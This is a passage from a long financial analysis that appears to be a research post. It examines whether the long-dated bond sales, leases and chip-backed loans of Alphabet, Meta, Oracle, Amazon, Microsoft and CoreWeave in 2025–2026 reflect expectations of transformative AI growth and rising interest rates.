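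Alphabet's 100-year bond was thus only a slightly bigger bet on rates than an ordinary 30-year bond. The sterling bond yielded about 6% when it was sold in February 2026 (City AM, *Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears*). By July it had lost more than 7% of its value (Lyon, 2026, *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure*). A rise of about half a percentage point in its yield is enough to cause that loss. Lyon attributes the fall to higher inflation expectations after the start of the Iran war and to growing doubts about the hyperscalers' earnings. Alphabet gained on paper, but neither cause reflects an expectation of explosive growth, and doubts about earnings are close to the opposite.

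Those doubts matter because a fixed coupon protects a company against a wider credit spread as well as against higher government bond yields. Alphabet's 30-year notes carried a 5.45% coupon in November 2025 and a 6.375% coupon in August 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Alphabet $17.5 billion notes offering* and *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*. At the later rate, the November notes would be worth about 88 cents on the dollar. The Business Times' *Alphabet raises US$25 billion from sought-after bond sale* puts the spread on the 40-year notes sold in August at 1.3 points, which implies a long Treasury yield of about 5.2%. Meta's bankers used a Treasury yield of 4.66% for its longest notes in October 2025. So a little over half of the rise in Alphabet's coupon came from Treasury yields, and most of the rest from lenders wanting more for the risk of lending to Alphabet. A company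 that feared a wider spread would have had good reason to borrow long even if it expected government bond yields to stay the same.

### The right to repay early

We have assumed so far that the company must keep its bond until it matures. In practice, nearly all corporate bonds let the borrower repay early, and the terms determine whether it can save money by doing so if rates fall.

A fixed-price call lets the borrower repay early at a price set in advance, often the face value. If the market rate for the company's debt has fallen to 4% after five years, the old bond is worth about $123, but the company can retire it for $100 and borrow again at 4%. The company therefore gains if rates rise and can avoid the loss if they fall. Lenders charge a higher yield in return, by 0.6 percentage points a year in an estimate that Brown and Powers cite.

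Adding this to the 5.5% coupon raises the break-even probability in the example from 13% to about 25%, if the company can refinance after five years. The extra cost buys protection against falling rates, and a borrower confident that rates will rise has little use for that protection.

Meta's notes have a make-whole call instead. To repay early, Meta must pay the face value or the present value of the remaining payments, whichever is greater. The discount rate is the Treasury yield plus a fixed margin of 0.15 percentage points for the 30-year notes and 0.2 for the 40-year notes.

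If the Treasury yield in the example falls to 3%, the company can borrow at 4%. With a margin of 0.15 points, the call price is the value of the remaining payments discounted at 3.15%, or about $140, for a bond worth about $123. If rates instead jump to 10%, the call price is $100 for a bond worth $59. The company would lose money by using the call in either case. Elsaify and Roussanov (2016), in *Why Do Firms Issue Callable Bonds?*, get the same result in their own example and find that refinancing almost never pays, because the margin is far below any credit spread at which a company could realistically borrow.

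Make-whole calls are still useful to companies that want to retire a whole bond, for instance before a merger or when they have spare cash. Elsaify and Roussanov think the main purpose is to reduce refinancing risk, the risk of having to replace maturing debt at a bad time. A make-whole call also costs the borrower less than a fixed-price call. Powers and Tsyplakov (2008), in *What Is the Cost of Financial Flexibility?*, found that make-whole calls added 0.13 to 0.24 percentage points to yields on average, though the cost fell in the later years of their sample.

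Meta chose a make-whole call over a fixed-price call, but the terms look too standard to suggest that it was confident rates wouldn't fall. In each of the last five years of Elsaify and Roussanov's sample, more than 90% of the bonds that nonfinancial companies sold had some kind of call, and fixed-price calls had become rare. Brown and Powers report that the industry usually sets the make-whole margin at 15% of the credit spread. Rounding that up to the next 0.05 percentage points gives the actual margin on all six of Meta's October 2025 tranches.

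Meta can also repay its long notes at face value during their last six months. This par call gives it some choice over when to refinance, but it comes so late that it has almost no effect on its bet on interest rates. Even if rates had fallen to 4%, repaying the example bond six months early would save only 75 cents per $100 borrowed.

### Buying the bond back

A borrower can realize its gain immediately by buying back its bonds. In the example, it would pay $59.15 to cancel a debt of $100. If it has spent its cash on data centers, it must borrow the $59.15 at 10%, and would then pay $5.92 a year and $59.15 at the end instead of $5.50 a year and $100. The two sets of payments have the same present value, so the buyback reduces the company's stated debt but does not add to its gain.

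Buying back bonds is also hard on a large scale. Elsaify and Roussanov examined 5,579 open-market repurchases between 1986 and 2013, in which companies bought bonds privately through dealers. The companies paid 95.23% of face value on average, but they typically retired only about a quarter of the issue and retired all of it in just 7% of cases. A company can instead make a tender offer, a public offer to all holders, but the holders then learn how much it wants the bonds back. The median price in tender offers was 107% of face value. A company trying to retire its whole bond in the example would therefore probably have to pay more than 59 cents on the dollar, which would reduce its gain.

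### Swapping the fixed rate away

A company can use an interest-rate swap to remove the bet while leaving the bond in place. Suppose that on the day it sells the bond, it agrees to receive 4.5% a year from a bank for 30 years and pay the bank a floating rate, currently 3.5%. It pays its bondholders 5.5%, receives 4.5% from the bank and pays the bank 3.5%, so its total cost is 4.5%, the same as on the five-year debt. If the floating rate later jumps to 9%, its total cost rises to 10%. The company still gains 41 cents on the dollar on the bond, but it loses about as much on the swap.

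The company in this example has borrowed for 30 years at an interest rate that moves with short-term rates. Its lenders can't ask for the money back before then, and its credit spread stays at one percentage point even if investors lose faith in it. A borrower might want this if it worried about refinancing and either had no opinion on interest rates or expected them to fall.

Conversely, a company with a floating-rate loan can agree to pay the bank 4.5% and receive the floating rate, which fixes its borrowing cost at 5.5% without a long bond. If the loan lasts only five years, the swap still protects the company from higher market rates afterwards, but a new lender may demand a larger spread or refuse to lend. A company could also enter the swap without borrowing, as a bet on higher rates.

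Elsaify and Roussanov report that companies used callable bonds to manage interest rates in the 1980s, but used them much less once swaps and similar contracts became widely available in the early 1990s. Since then, a company could easily have used swaps to act on its view of rates, so its bond maturities may not reflect that view. The swaps that the technology companies disclose are therefore as important to examine as their bonds.

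### When the debt is never repaid

Default, catastrophe or extremely fast growth can make repaying the $100 impossible or unimportant. In all three cases a believer might want to borrow a lot, but not necessarily for a long term.

A company that will go bankrupt in year ten and repay nothing does better with five-year debt if lenders suspect nothing until then, because it renews the debt once at 4.5% and saves a dollar a year. It does better with the 30-year bond if lenders notice the trouble in year five, because they would refuse to renew the short debt or charge far more for it, while holders of the long bond could only sell at a loss. So the prospect of default is a reason to borrow long when lenders will learn of the danger before they renew the short debt. A pessimist about the AI boom would probably expect such a warning, perhaps from disappointing earnings.

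The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that kills everyone. Chow and colleagues calculate that with an even chance of extinction next year, borrowing is worthwhile at any interest rate below 100%. With a smaller risk of 5% a year, a one-year loan at 5.5% costs about 0.2% on average, and one at 4.5% has a negative average cost. The risk is a strong reason to borrow more at either rate, but the lower rate is still better. If the catastrophe comes without warning, the best debt is short-term debt that the borrower keeps renewing.

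Chow and colleagues point out that an investor who bets on falling bond prices can lose in this case, because the market may never get a chance to correct. A borrower has already had the money, so it needs the correction only to justify paying extra for a long maturity. If lenders saw the danger a few years ahead and stopped lending, a company with a 30-year bond would keep its money, while one with five-year debt might have to repay it.

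However, this advantage helps only a borrower that can use the money before a catastrophe. Chow and colleagues suggest spending it on wild parties or AI safety research. A company that builds data centers gets most of its return in later years, so an approaching catastrophe makes both the investment and the debt less attractive. Its owners could benefit by paying themselves large dividends from the borrowed money, but borrowing to build is weak evidence that they are doing it for this reason.

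Explosive growth can also make debt trivial to repay. If a company's revenue grew by 30% a year for 25 years, a $100 debt would be as small relative to its revenue as a 14-cent debt is today. A company that expects this growth should borrow more now. But if both the 5.5% bond and the 10% bond will be trivial to repay, the difference between them will also be trivial, and the company has little reason to pay extra for the 5.5% bond.

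The 13% break-even holds if the company's owners value a dollar gained after the jump as much as a dollar of extra interest paid before it. If the company's shares rise sharply when AI succeeds, its owners may not care much about saving another few billion dollars on interest. If they value a dollar half as much after the jump as before it, the break-even doubles to about 27%.

The long bond is much more valuable to a company that loses the AI race while a rival's success drives up interest rates. Its revenue might stagnate just as new debt begins to cost 10%, and paying $5.50 instead of $10 a year on each $100 borrowed could help keep it solvent. Long-term fixed-rate debt is therefore a sensible hedge for a company that takes explosive growth seriously but doubts it will be the one to profit.

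## The long-dated bonds of the large technology companies

The third premise is that AI companies have borrowed at fixed rates for terms of decades, and have done so more than before. They have sold far more long bonds than they used to, but mainly because they have sold more bonds of every kind, and long bonds now make up a smaller share of the total. The average maturity of the dollar bonds Meta sold fell from about 23 years in August 2024 to 19 years in October 2025 and 13 years in November 2026.

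### The sales since 2025

Oracle began the run of very large bond sales in September 2025 by borrowing $18 billion. Simpson Thacher's *Oracle Completes $18 Billion Senior Notes Offering* (2025) lists six tranches, including $2 billion of 40-year notes at 6.1%. Investors placed orders for nearly $88 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025).

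Meta's $30 billion sale followed five weeks later and drew orders of about $125 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta's Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025) puts the previous record at $120 billion, for a 2018 sale by the pharmacy company CVS. In November, Alphabet sold $17.5 billion of dollar bonds, some due in 50 years, and Amazon sold $15 billion. Amazon's longest notes have a coupon of 5.55% and mature in 2065, according to *Amazon closes $15 billion multi-tranche bond offering* (2025).

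The bond sales got larger in 2026. Oracle raised $25 billion in early February, with orders reaching a record $129 billion according to the newsletter navnoorbawa. A week later Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar bonds, then sterling and Swiss franc bonds the next day. Amazon raised $37 billion and €14.5 billion in March, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale*. Meta borrowed $25 billion in April, Amazon $25 billion in July and Alphabet $25 billion in August.

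No hyperscaler sold a large dollar bond for almost three months after that. Microsoft ended the pause on 29 October with its own $25 billion sale, and Oracle and Meta followed within a week. By then hyperscalers and data center developers had raised more than $313 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2026, almost three times the total for all of 2025, according to *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle* (Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia).

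| Company and date | Amount | Maturities (years) | Coupon on longest notes | Spread on longest notes (points) | Peak orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Sept 2025 | $18bn | 5–40 | 6.1% | 1.37 | $88bn |
| Meta, Oct 2025 | $30bn | 5–40 | 5.75% | 1.1 | $125bn |
| Amazon, Nov 2025 | $15bn | 3–40 | 5.55% | 0.85 | $80bn |
| Alphabet, Feb 2026 | $20bn | 3–40 | 5.75% | – | over $100bn |
| Alphabet, Feb 2026 | £5.5bn | 3–100 | 6.125% | 1.2 | – |
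| Alphabet, Aug 2026 | $25bn | 2–40 | 6.5% | 1.3 | $115bn |
| Microsoft, Oct 2026 | $25bn | 2–40 | 6.35% | 1.05 | $115bn |
| Oracle, Nov 2026 | $10bn | 3–20 | 8.65% | 3.35 | $38bn |
| Meta, Nov 2026 | $15bn | 5–30 | 7.5% | 2.2 | $58bn |
| Meta, Nov 2026 | €9bn | 4–38 | 6.4% | 3.33 | €53bn |

The spreads are over government bonds, except for Meta's euro notes, where the comparison is with the euro swap rate.

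Peak orders exaggerate demand because banks start with a generous yield, collect orders and then lower the yield, and some investors drop out. Hall (2025) reports that the spread on Amazon's 40-year notes fell from 1.15 percentage points in early discussions to 0.85. Investors withdrew about half of the $80 billion in orders as the spread narrowed, sources told the financial news service 9fin. In July 2026, orders for Amazon's bonds peaked at $62 billion and ended at roughly $41 billion, according to The Next Web's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*.

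### How much of the money is long-term

A sale that includes 40-year notes may still consist mostly of shorter debt. One way to summarize the mix is the weighted average maturity, in which each tranche counts in proportion to the money it raised. For Meta's October 2025 sale, with amounts in billions of dollars:

(4 × 5 + 4 × 7 + 6.5 × 10 + 4.5 × 20 + 6.5 × 30 + 4.5 × 40) / 30 = 578 / 30 = 19.3 years

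The table below shows the same calculation for other sales. Maturity is the year of repayment minus the year of sale, which can be off by up to a year. The one exception is an Oracle tranche due in February 2037, which counts as ten-year debt.

| Sale | 5 years or less | 6–10 years | 11–29 years | 30 years or more | Average maturity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 ($8.5bn) | 18% | 32% | 0% | 50% | 20.8 |
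| Meta, Aug 2024 ($10.5bn) | 10% | 33% | 0% | 57% | 23.3 |
| Oracle, Feb 2025 ($7.75bn) | 26% | 39% | 0% | 35% | 16.1 |
| Oracle, Sept 2025 ($18bn) | 17% | 39% | 14% | 31% | 17.3 |
| Meta, Oct 2025 ($30bn) | 13% | 35% | 15% | 37% | 19.3 |
| Amazon, Nov 2025 ($15bn) | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 15.8 |
| Alphabet, Feb 2026 ($20bn) | 28% | 36% | 8% | 29% | 15.3 |
| Microsoft, Oct 2026 ($25bn) | 42% | 26% | 8% | 24% | 13.3 |
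| Oracle, Nov 2026 ($10bn) | 38% | 48% | 15% | 0% | 8.6 |
| Meta, Nov 2026 ($15bn) | 22% | 48% | 12% | 18% | 13.1 |
| Meta, Nov 2026 (€9bn) | 19% | 25% | 39% | 17% | 15.3 |

The three dollar bond sales from autumn 2025 raised $63 billion, 34% of it in bonds of 30 years or more. The four from 2026 raised $70 billion, 21% of it in bonds that long. The 2026 figure omits several of the year's largest sales, including Amazon's $37 billion sale, so the share for the whole year could be higher. However, Alphabet's August sale looks similar to those in the table, with 32% of the money due within five years and 10% in 40 years, based on the amounts in The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026).

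A company convinced that interest rates would rise sharply within a decade would want to avoid short- and medium-term debt. But Meta must repay nearly half of its October 2025 borrowing by 2035, and Microsoft must repay 68% of its October 2026 borrowing by 2036.

Some of the debt has a floating rate. Mint's *Microsoft plans $25 billion through bond sale* lists two floating-rate tranches of $1 billion each, and Alphabet's August sale included $1.75 billion of floating-rate notes. All of these mature within three years, so they expose the companies to rising rates only briefly.

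### Compared with earlier bonds

Meta offers the best comparison over time because its bond sales before and after the jump in AI spending had similar structures. Davis Polk's *Meta Platforms $8.5 billion senior notes offering* shows that half of that debt was for 30 or 40 years. The share rose to 57% in Meta's August 2024 sale. In October 2025, Meta sold $11 billion of such notes, compared with the about $17 billion it would have sold if it had kept the August 2024 mix.

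That was still almost twice the $6 billion it had sold in 2024, so Meta would now gain more from a jump in interest rates. But any company that needs three times as much cash and keeps roughly the same mix of maturities ends up with more long-term debt. A shift towards longer maturities would be evidence that Meta had changed its view on interest rates, whereas Meta shifted towards shorter ones.

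Large technology companies also sold 40-year bonds long before the AI build-out began. In August 2020, 40-year notes made up $2 billion of Alphabet's $10 billion sale, or 20%, compared with 9% of its dollar sale in February 2026. Microsoft sold $2 billion of 40-year notes in 2017, as part of a $17 billion sale, and the same amount in 2026, when it borrowed $25 billion. In 2020 and 2021, it also exchanged some of its older bonds for new ones due as late as 2062. Interest rates were close to their lowest in those years, which would have made it a good time to fix a rate for decades.

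The trend in Oracle's debt maturities is less clear at first. In its February 2025 sale, Oracle sold $2.75 billion of 30- and 40-year notes, 35% of the total (Freshfields, 2025). In September the share fell to 31%, but the average maturity rose by about a year because Oracle added 20-year notes and sold nothing shorter than five years. By November 2026 it was selling nothing longer than 20 years.

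Amazon sold about $18 billion of bonds in 2021, according to 9fin, and $8.25 billion in November 2022, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*. Its $15 billion sale in 2025 was therefore not unusually large. Amazon then issued $92 billion of debt in roughly the first half of 2026, by Fortune's (2026) count, so the big change was in how often it borrowed and how much it raised in each sale.

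The falling shares may partly reflect limited demand for 40-year bonds. Most of the 40-year tranches are similar in size: $2 billion for Oracle in September 2025, $2 billion for Amazon, $1.75 billion and $2.5 billion for Alphabet, and $2 billion for Microsoft. Only Meta's, at $4.5 billion, is much larger. If lenders will buy only a couple of billion dollars of 40-year debt at a time without demanding a much higher yield, a company that borrows $25 billion has to sell most of it at shorter maturities, whatever it thinks about interest rates.

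An analyst's comment on Amazon's March sale supports this. Amazon was considering up to 19 notes in two currencies, and Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights told Treasury & Risk (2026) that hyperscalers need to reach every group of investors they can, across maturities and currencies. No similar constraint would have kept the companies from selling more 30-year notes, at least in 2025, since Meta sold $6.5 billion of them in one day.

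### The 100-year bond and other currencies

Alphabet's century bond attracted more attention than any other, but it raised just £1 billion, about 4% of the nearly $32 billion that Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) reports Alphabet borrowed over two days. Deutsche Börse gives the coupon as 6.125% and quotes an analyst who says that Motorola was the last technology company to sell a century bond, in 1997. That would put Motorola's bond after IBM's.

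The dollar bonds Alphabet sold that week had ordinary maturities. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists seven tranches from three to 40 years, and the largest, $4.25 billion, was for ten years. The sterling bonds had unusually long maturities. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026) puts the sterling total at £5.5 billion, and about 41% of that was borrowed for 32 or 100 years.

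The century bond alone adds 18 years to the average maturity of the sterling sale, which makes the sale look like a bigger bet on interest rates than it is. In the earlier example of a jump to 10%, the borrower gained only four cents more on the dollar from a 100-year bond than from a 30-year bond.

The Swiss franc bonds ran for no more than 25 years, according to The Edge Singapore. Alphabet kept adding currencies after that, and the maturities differed widely from one market to the next:

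- In May 2026 it sold €9 billion and C$8.5 billion. Six of the nine billion euros fall due between 2032 and 2045, on the amounts in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) (the exact figure is €6.25 billion).
- In August it sold A$5.5 billion, with nothing longer than 20 years. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists A$2.25 billion of floating-rate notes, or 41% of the total.
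- In November it sold HK$16 billion and S$2.28 billion, together worth about $3.8 billion. On the terms in Asharq Al-Awsat, roughly three-quarters falls due within five years, but S$680 million runs for 30 years at 3.8%.
- Later that month it sold another C$6 billion, according to Head Topics' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in four-tranche Canadian bond offering*.

If Alphabet had chosen these maturities to act on a forecast of world interest rates, we would expect it to have issued similar kinds of debt in each currency. It is hard to think of an AI forecast that would justify issuing 100-year debt in London and floating-rate debt in Sydney six months later. The maturities are more consistent with Alphabet selling whatever local investors wanted to buy.

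Low yields abroad also attract these companies. The Straits Times' *Meta sells first bonds in euros, raises €9 billion* mentions lower borrowing costs in Europe and the chance to match foreign assets with debt in the same currency. However, a 3.8% rate in Singapore dollars isn't directly comparable to a 6.5% rate in US dollars, because the exchange rate may change over 30 years.

### Why maturities got shorter at the end of 2026

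Long-term borrowing had become expensive by November 2026, particularly for Oracle and Meta. *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), a German article on Oracle's bonds, reports that the spread on notes due in 2046 had risen from 1.7 percentage points in February to 3.35, and the spread on notes due in 2029 from 0.95 to 2.4. The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* reports that the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, one step above junk, in July.

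Meta kept a high credit rating but paid much more to borrow than before. The spread on its 30-year notes was 0.9 percentage points higher than on a similar bond in April, according to CoinGape's *Meta Launches First Ever Euro Denominated Bond Offering*. *Meta Anleihe* (2026), which takes its figures from the filed term sheet, gives spreads of 1.1 points on the five-year notes and 2.2 points on the 30-year notes. The coupon was 5.85% on the five-year notes and 7.5% on the 30-year notes.

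So Meta had to pay 1.65 points more a year to borrow for 30 years than for five, up from about 1.4 points in October 2025. By the method used above for the 2025 notes, the 30-year notes would pay off only if there were a large enough chance of long rates jumping by about 4.4 points after five years. The minimum chance rose from about 20% in October 2025 to about 27% by November 2026.

Meta might therefore have sold less long-term debt because it had become more expensive, with no change in what the company expected from AI. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from a wider credit spread and the rest from higher government bond yields. A company that still wanted to bet on higher interest rates could have avoided much of that cost by selling five-year notes and fixing a longer rate with a swap.

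Meta did sell €1.5 billion of euro bonds due in 2065, at 6.4%. A second German article, also called *Meta Anleihe* (2026), reports €53 billion of orders, a European record for a company. Even including the euro bonds, only about 18% of what Meta borrowed that week was for 30 years or more, half the share in October 2025.

The companies also sought money from shareholders. Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion from share sales in June, according to *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026). CNA's *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* reports that Meta's planned equity raising could reach $97.5 billion. Oracle sold $10 billion of shares alongside its $10 billion of notes (Oracle, 2026).

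This fits poorly with a confident belief in explosive growth. If Meta's managers expected AI to multiply its profits, selling shares at today's price would give away part of that gain, while even a 7.5% bond would let existing shareholders keep it. Meta may have had little choice, since S&P had just lowered its rating outlook to negative and more debt might have led to a downgrade. But a company sure of enormous profits within a few years should have been more willing than most to accept a lower rating.

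### Microsoft stayed away for nine years

Microsoft had not sold a bond in the US investment-grade market since 2017, even though it was one of the largest builders of AI data centers throughout that period. As a major investor in OpenAI, it also had a close view of the technology's progress. Moody's and S&P both give Microsoft their highest credit rating, so it could have borrowed for 40 years more cheaply than any of its rivals. If expectations about AI were the main reason for selling long bonds, Microsoft would have been an obvious seller in 2025.

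In hindsight, Microsoft made a small mistake by waiting. In November 2025 Amazon, which has a lower credit rating, paid 5.45% on 30-year bonds and 5.55% on 40-year bonds. Eleven months later Microsoft paid 6.25% and 6.35%, 0.8 percentage points more on each. That adds about $48 million a year in interest on its $4 billion of 30-year notes and $2 billion of 40-year notes. Microsoft's finance department may not have considered that amount worth worrying about.

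Microsoft had room to borrow while it stayed out of the bond market. Mint reports that the company had $35.5 billion of total debt before the sale, against $470.5 billion of shareholders' equity. Smith and colleagues cite a CreditSights estimate that the new bonds would raise its debt, including leases, to 0.7 times its yearly earnings before certain costs. Microsoft probably didn't need the money earlier, which suggests that the hyperscalers sold bonds when they ran short of cash rather than when they saw a chance to lock in rates.

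Microsoft's 2026 sale doesn't look much like a bet on higher rates either. It has the largest share of debt due within five years of any sale in the table above, at 42%. Microsoft sold relatively little long-term debt even though its spread was only half a percentage point higher at 30 years than at five, and even though long-term debt was cheaper for it that autumn than for Alphabet, Meta or Oracle.

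### What the companies said about the money

The filings describe the uses of the bond proceeds in very broad terms. Microsoft's prospectus lists working capital, capital expenditure, share repurchases, acquisitions and debt repayment, and Mint notes that the prospectus sets aside no part of the $25 billion for AI. Oracle's November 2026 list is almost the same, with dividends added. finanzen.at's *Amazon Raises $15 Bln In First Bond Sale Since 2022* (2025) gives a similar list for Amazon. Meta used nearly identical language in 2023, before its AI spending rose sharply.

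These lists are standard legal text that leaves the companies free to choose how they spend the money. They also matter less than they seem to, because money is interchangeable. If Amazon uses a bond's proceeds to repay old debt, it has more of its own cash left for data centers.

Meta was more specific with investors, telling them in October 2025 that it would use the bonds to "term out" funding for AI and data centers, according to The DESK. This means replacing short-term funding with long-term debt. The statement does address maturity, but a cautious treasurer could say something similar about any long construction project. PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge* describes the purpose more loosely as general liquidity. Meta also raised money for data centers through separate companies, which the bonds don't include.

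Finance chiefs have said little about the timing of their borrowing and less about its maturity. The day before Microsoft's sale, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company would raise funds "when we believe it is attractive to do so". Her remark would apply equally to a two-year note and a 40-year one. In announcing these sales, none of the companies explained why it wanted some of the money for 40 years rather than ten.

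Outside observers have suggested reasons for the companies' borrowing. Transport Topics reports that JPMorgan analysts called late 2025 an "opportune" time for Amazon to add debt and gain flexibility. When Oracle sold its $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, companies of all kinds were borrowing to take advantage of falling yields and unusually low credit spreads, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). Most of these companies were not building data centers. Together they sold more than $190 billion of bonds that month.

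The companies' statements about future borrowing are more informative. Alphabet told investors in August 2026 that it planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year, Dina reports. After its July sale, Amazon considered its dollar funding for 2026 complete, people familiar with the matter told Transport Topics. Oracle committed to adding only $10 billion of gross debt through its 2030 fiscal year. A treasurer who expected rates to jump would want to borrow years of funding at once, before lenders expected it too. Alphabet and Amazon instead seem to be borrowing about as much as they need each year, and Alphabet is willing to pay whatever the rate is at each sale.

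## Leases, chip-backed loans and the borrowing of AI laboratories

Much of the debt behind the AI build-out is not in the hyperscalers' own bonds. Meta will rent its largest data center from a separate company that borrowed the money to build it. CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrows against its AI chips for five or six years, often at a floating rate. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised far more by selling shares than by borrowing from banks. Little of this looks like a rush to fix interest rates for decades, so it seems to count against treating the companies' borrowing as evidence of what they believe. How much it counts depends on whether they could have borrowed for longer.

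### Meta's four-year lease on Hyperion

Hyperion is a data center campus under construction in rural Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it had moved the project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and each pays its share of the roughly $27 billion cost of the buildings, power, cooling and network connections. The financing works as follows:

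1. Beignet Investor, a company that exists only for this project, sold $27.3 billion of bonds with a fixed coupon of 6.581%, due in May 2049. The terms appear in *Hyperion SPV* (2026), a compilation of public information about the deal.
2. The joint venture pays for the construction, which Meta manages.
3. When the campus is ready, Meta rents all of it for four years and has options to extend the lease.
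4. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the bonds, so no large sum falls due in 2049.
5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the joint venture for a fall in the site's value, up to a cap. This promise is called a residual value guarantee.

Beignet repays its debt gradually (Climateer Invest 2025, reposting Bloomberg), so the debt is effectively shorter than its final date suggests. If Beignet made equal yearly payments for 24 years, it would pay about $2.3 billion a year, and the average dollar of principal would be outstanding for about 15 years. For the notes that Meta sold in its own name two weeks later, the average was 19 years.

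The bonds pay a fixed rate, so the investors would lose if market rates jumped. It is less clear who would gain, because Meta didn't explain in its announcement how the joint venture will set the rent for renewals. If the two sides have already agreed on the later rents, Meta has secured a low financing cost until 2049 without promising to stay. If the rent follows the market, the joint venture could raise it, and most of the gain would go to the Blue Owl funds.

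Meta carries much of the risk that it won't need the site. In a made-up example, the guarantee covers any fall in value below $20 billion, up to a cap of $6 billion. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth only $11 billion, Meta pays $6 billion and the joint venture bears the other $3 billion, which falls first on its owners and then on its bondholders. The guarantee ends after 16 years, although by then Beignet should have repaid a good part of the debt. The investment blogger findvalue23 writes in *Study* that Meta must also cover construction costs above 105% of the budget, and that these promises helped the bonds earn an A+ rating, one level below Meta's own.

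A company that signs a lease also chooses a maturity, which is how long it promises to pay. Data center leases for hyperscalers usually run for at least ten years, according to Bisnow, a property news site. Meta wanted four, and MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* says Meta gave the guarantee to persuade the joint venture to accept such a short lease. Meta also accepted a higher interest rate. Beignet's coupon is almost a percentage point above the 5.625% on Meta's own 30-year notes, and Meta pays the difference through its rent. findvalue23 puts the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years, but this assumes that Beignet repays no principal until the end. With equal yearly payments, it would be about $4.2 billion.

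That is a lot for Meta to pay for the right to leave its largest data center after four years, and a company certain that AI would soon transform the economy would hardly expect to use that right. However, Meta may have wanted the structure mainly because the joint venture keeps the bonds off its balance sheet. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, approved this treatment but singled it out as an especially difficult judgment. If we count the Beignet bonds as Meta's debt, the share of its October 2025 borrowing due in 30 years or more falls from 37% to 19%.

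### CoreWeave's loans against chips

CoreWeave buys AI chips, mostly made by Nvidia, and rents out their computing power. It pays for many of the chips with delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit a sum and the borrower takes it in stages as the equipment arrives. A CoreWeave subsidiary borrows the money and pledges nearly everything it owns, including the chips and the contract with the customer who will use them. According to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*, the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 is non-recourse, which means that if the subsidiary can't pay, the lenders can take its assets but have no claim on the parent company.

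CoreWeave numbers these loans, and the terms of the three from 2026 are listed below. SOFR, the secured overnight financing rate, is a market rate for overnight loans backed by Treasuries.

| Loan | Amount | Interest rate | Due | Customer contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | $8.5bn | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | Strong enough for an A3 rating |
| 5.0 | $3.1bn | SOFR + 4.5 points | November 2031 | Two customers below investment grade |
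| 5.5 | $2.6bn | SOFR + 5.5 points | September 2031 | About three years long on average |

The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes the first of these as the first chip-backed financing rated investment grade, which means rating agencies consider default unlikely. The lenders relied at least as much on the customer's promise to pay as on CoreWeave itself, which is why CoreWeave paid twice the spread a little later, when its customers were financially weaker.

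A floating rate exposes CoreWeave to a rise in short-term interest rates, which a believer in transformative AI should fear. If SOFR rose by three percentage points, the $3.1 billion loan, once fully drawn, would cost an extra $93 million a year unless CoreWeave had hedged with a swap. The $8.5 billion loan has fixed and floating parts, which cost the same if SOFR averages 3.65%. A borrower who expected short-term rates to jump well before 2032 would have wanted as much of the loan as possible at the fixed rate.

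The maturities of CoreWeave's loans are weaker evidence of its expectations, because the collateral limits how long the loans can run. A chip loses value as faster ones appear, and few lenders would accept today's chips as security for a payment in 2056. CoreWeave says it designed the 5.0 loan to follow the deployment schedule and useful life of the equipment. Lenders took slightly more risk than before with the 5.5 loan, which runs for about five years while the customer contracts run for only three. They are relying on customers to renew or on someone else wanting the chips in 2029. CoreWeave presents this as a sign of confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, but lenders also charged a wider spread than on its other recent loans, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

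### OpenAI and the companies that borrow for it

OpenAI has little bank debt for its size. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*, in October 2024 it arranged a $4 billion revolving credit line, which lets the company borrow up to a limit, repay and borrow again. By the time OpenAI completed a $122 billion share sale in 2026, the line had grown to about $4.7 billion (LeMagIT's *OpenAI lève finalement 122 milliards de dollars* (2026)). Bank of America then lent OpenAI $520 million in July, enough to make it one of the company's largest lenders, a source told Reuters in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review.

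Other companies have borrowed much more on OpenAI's behalf. Oracle is building data centers for it. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle announced in November 2026 that share sales, bonds and planned vendor financing (suppliers letting the buyer pay later) had covered the whole cost of their contract. Some of the money from the 20-year notes Oracle sold that month therefore probably pays for OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI itself has sold no comparable notes.

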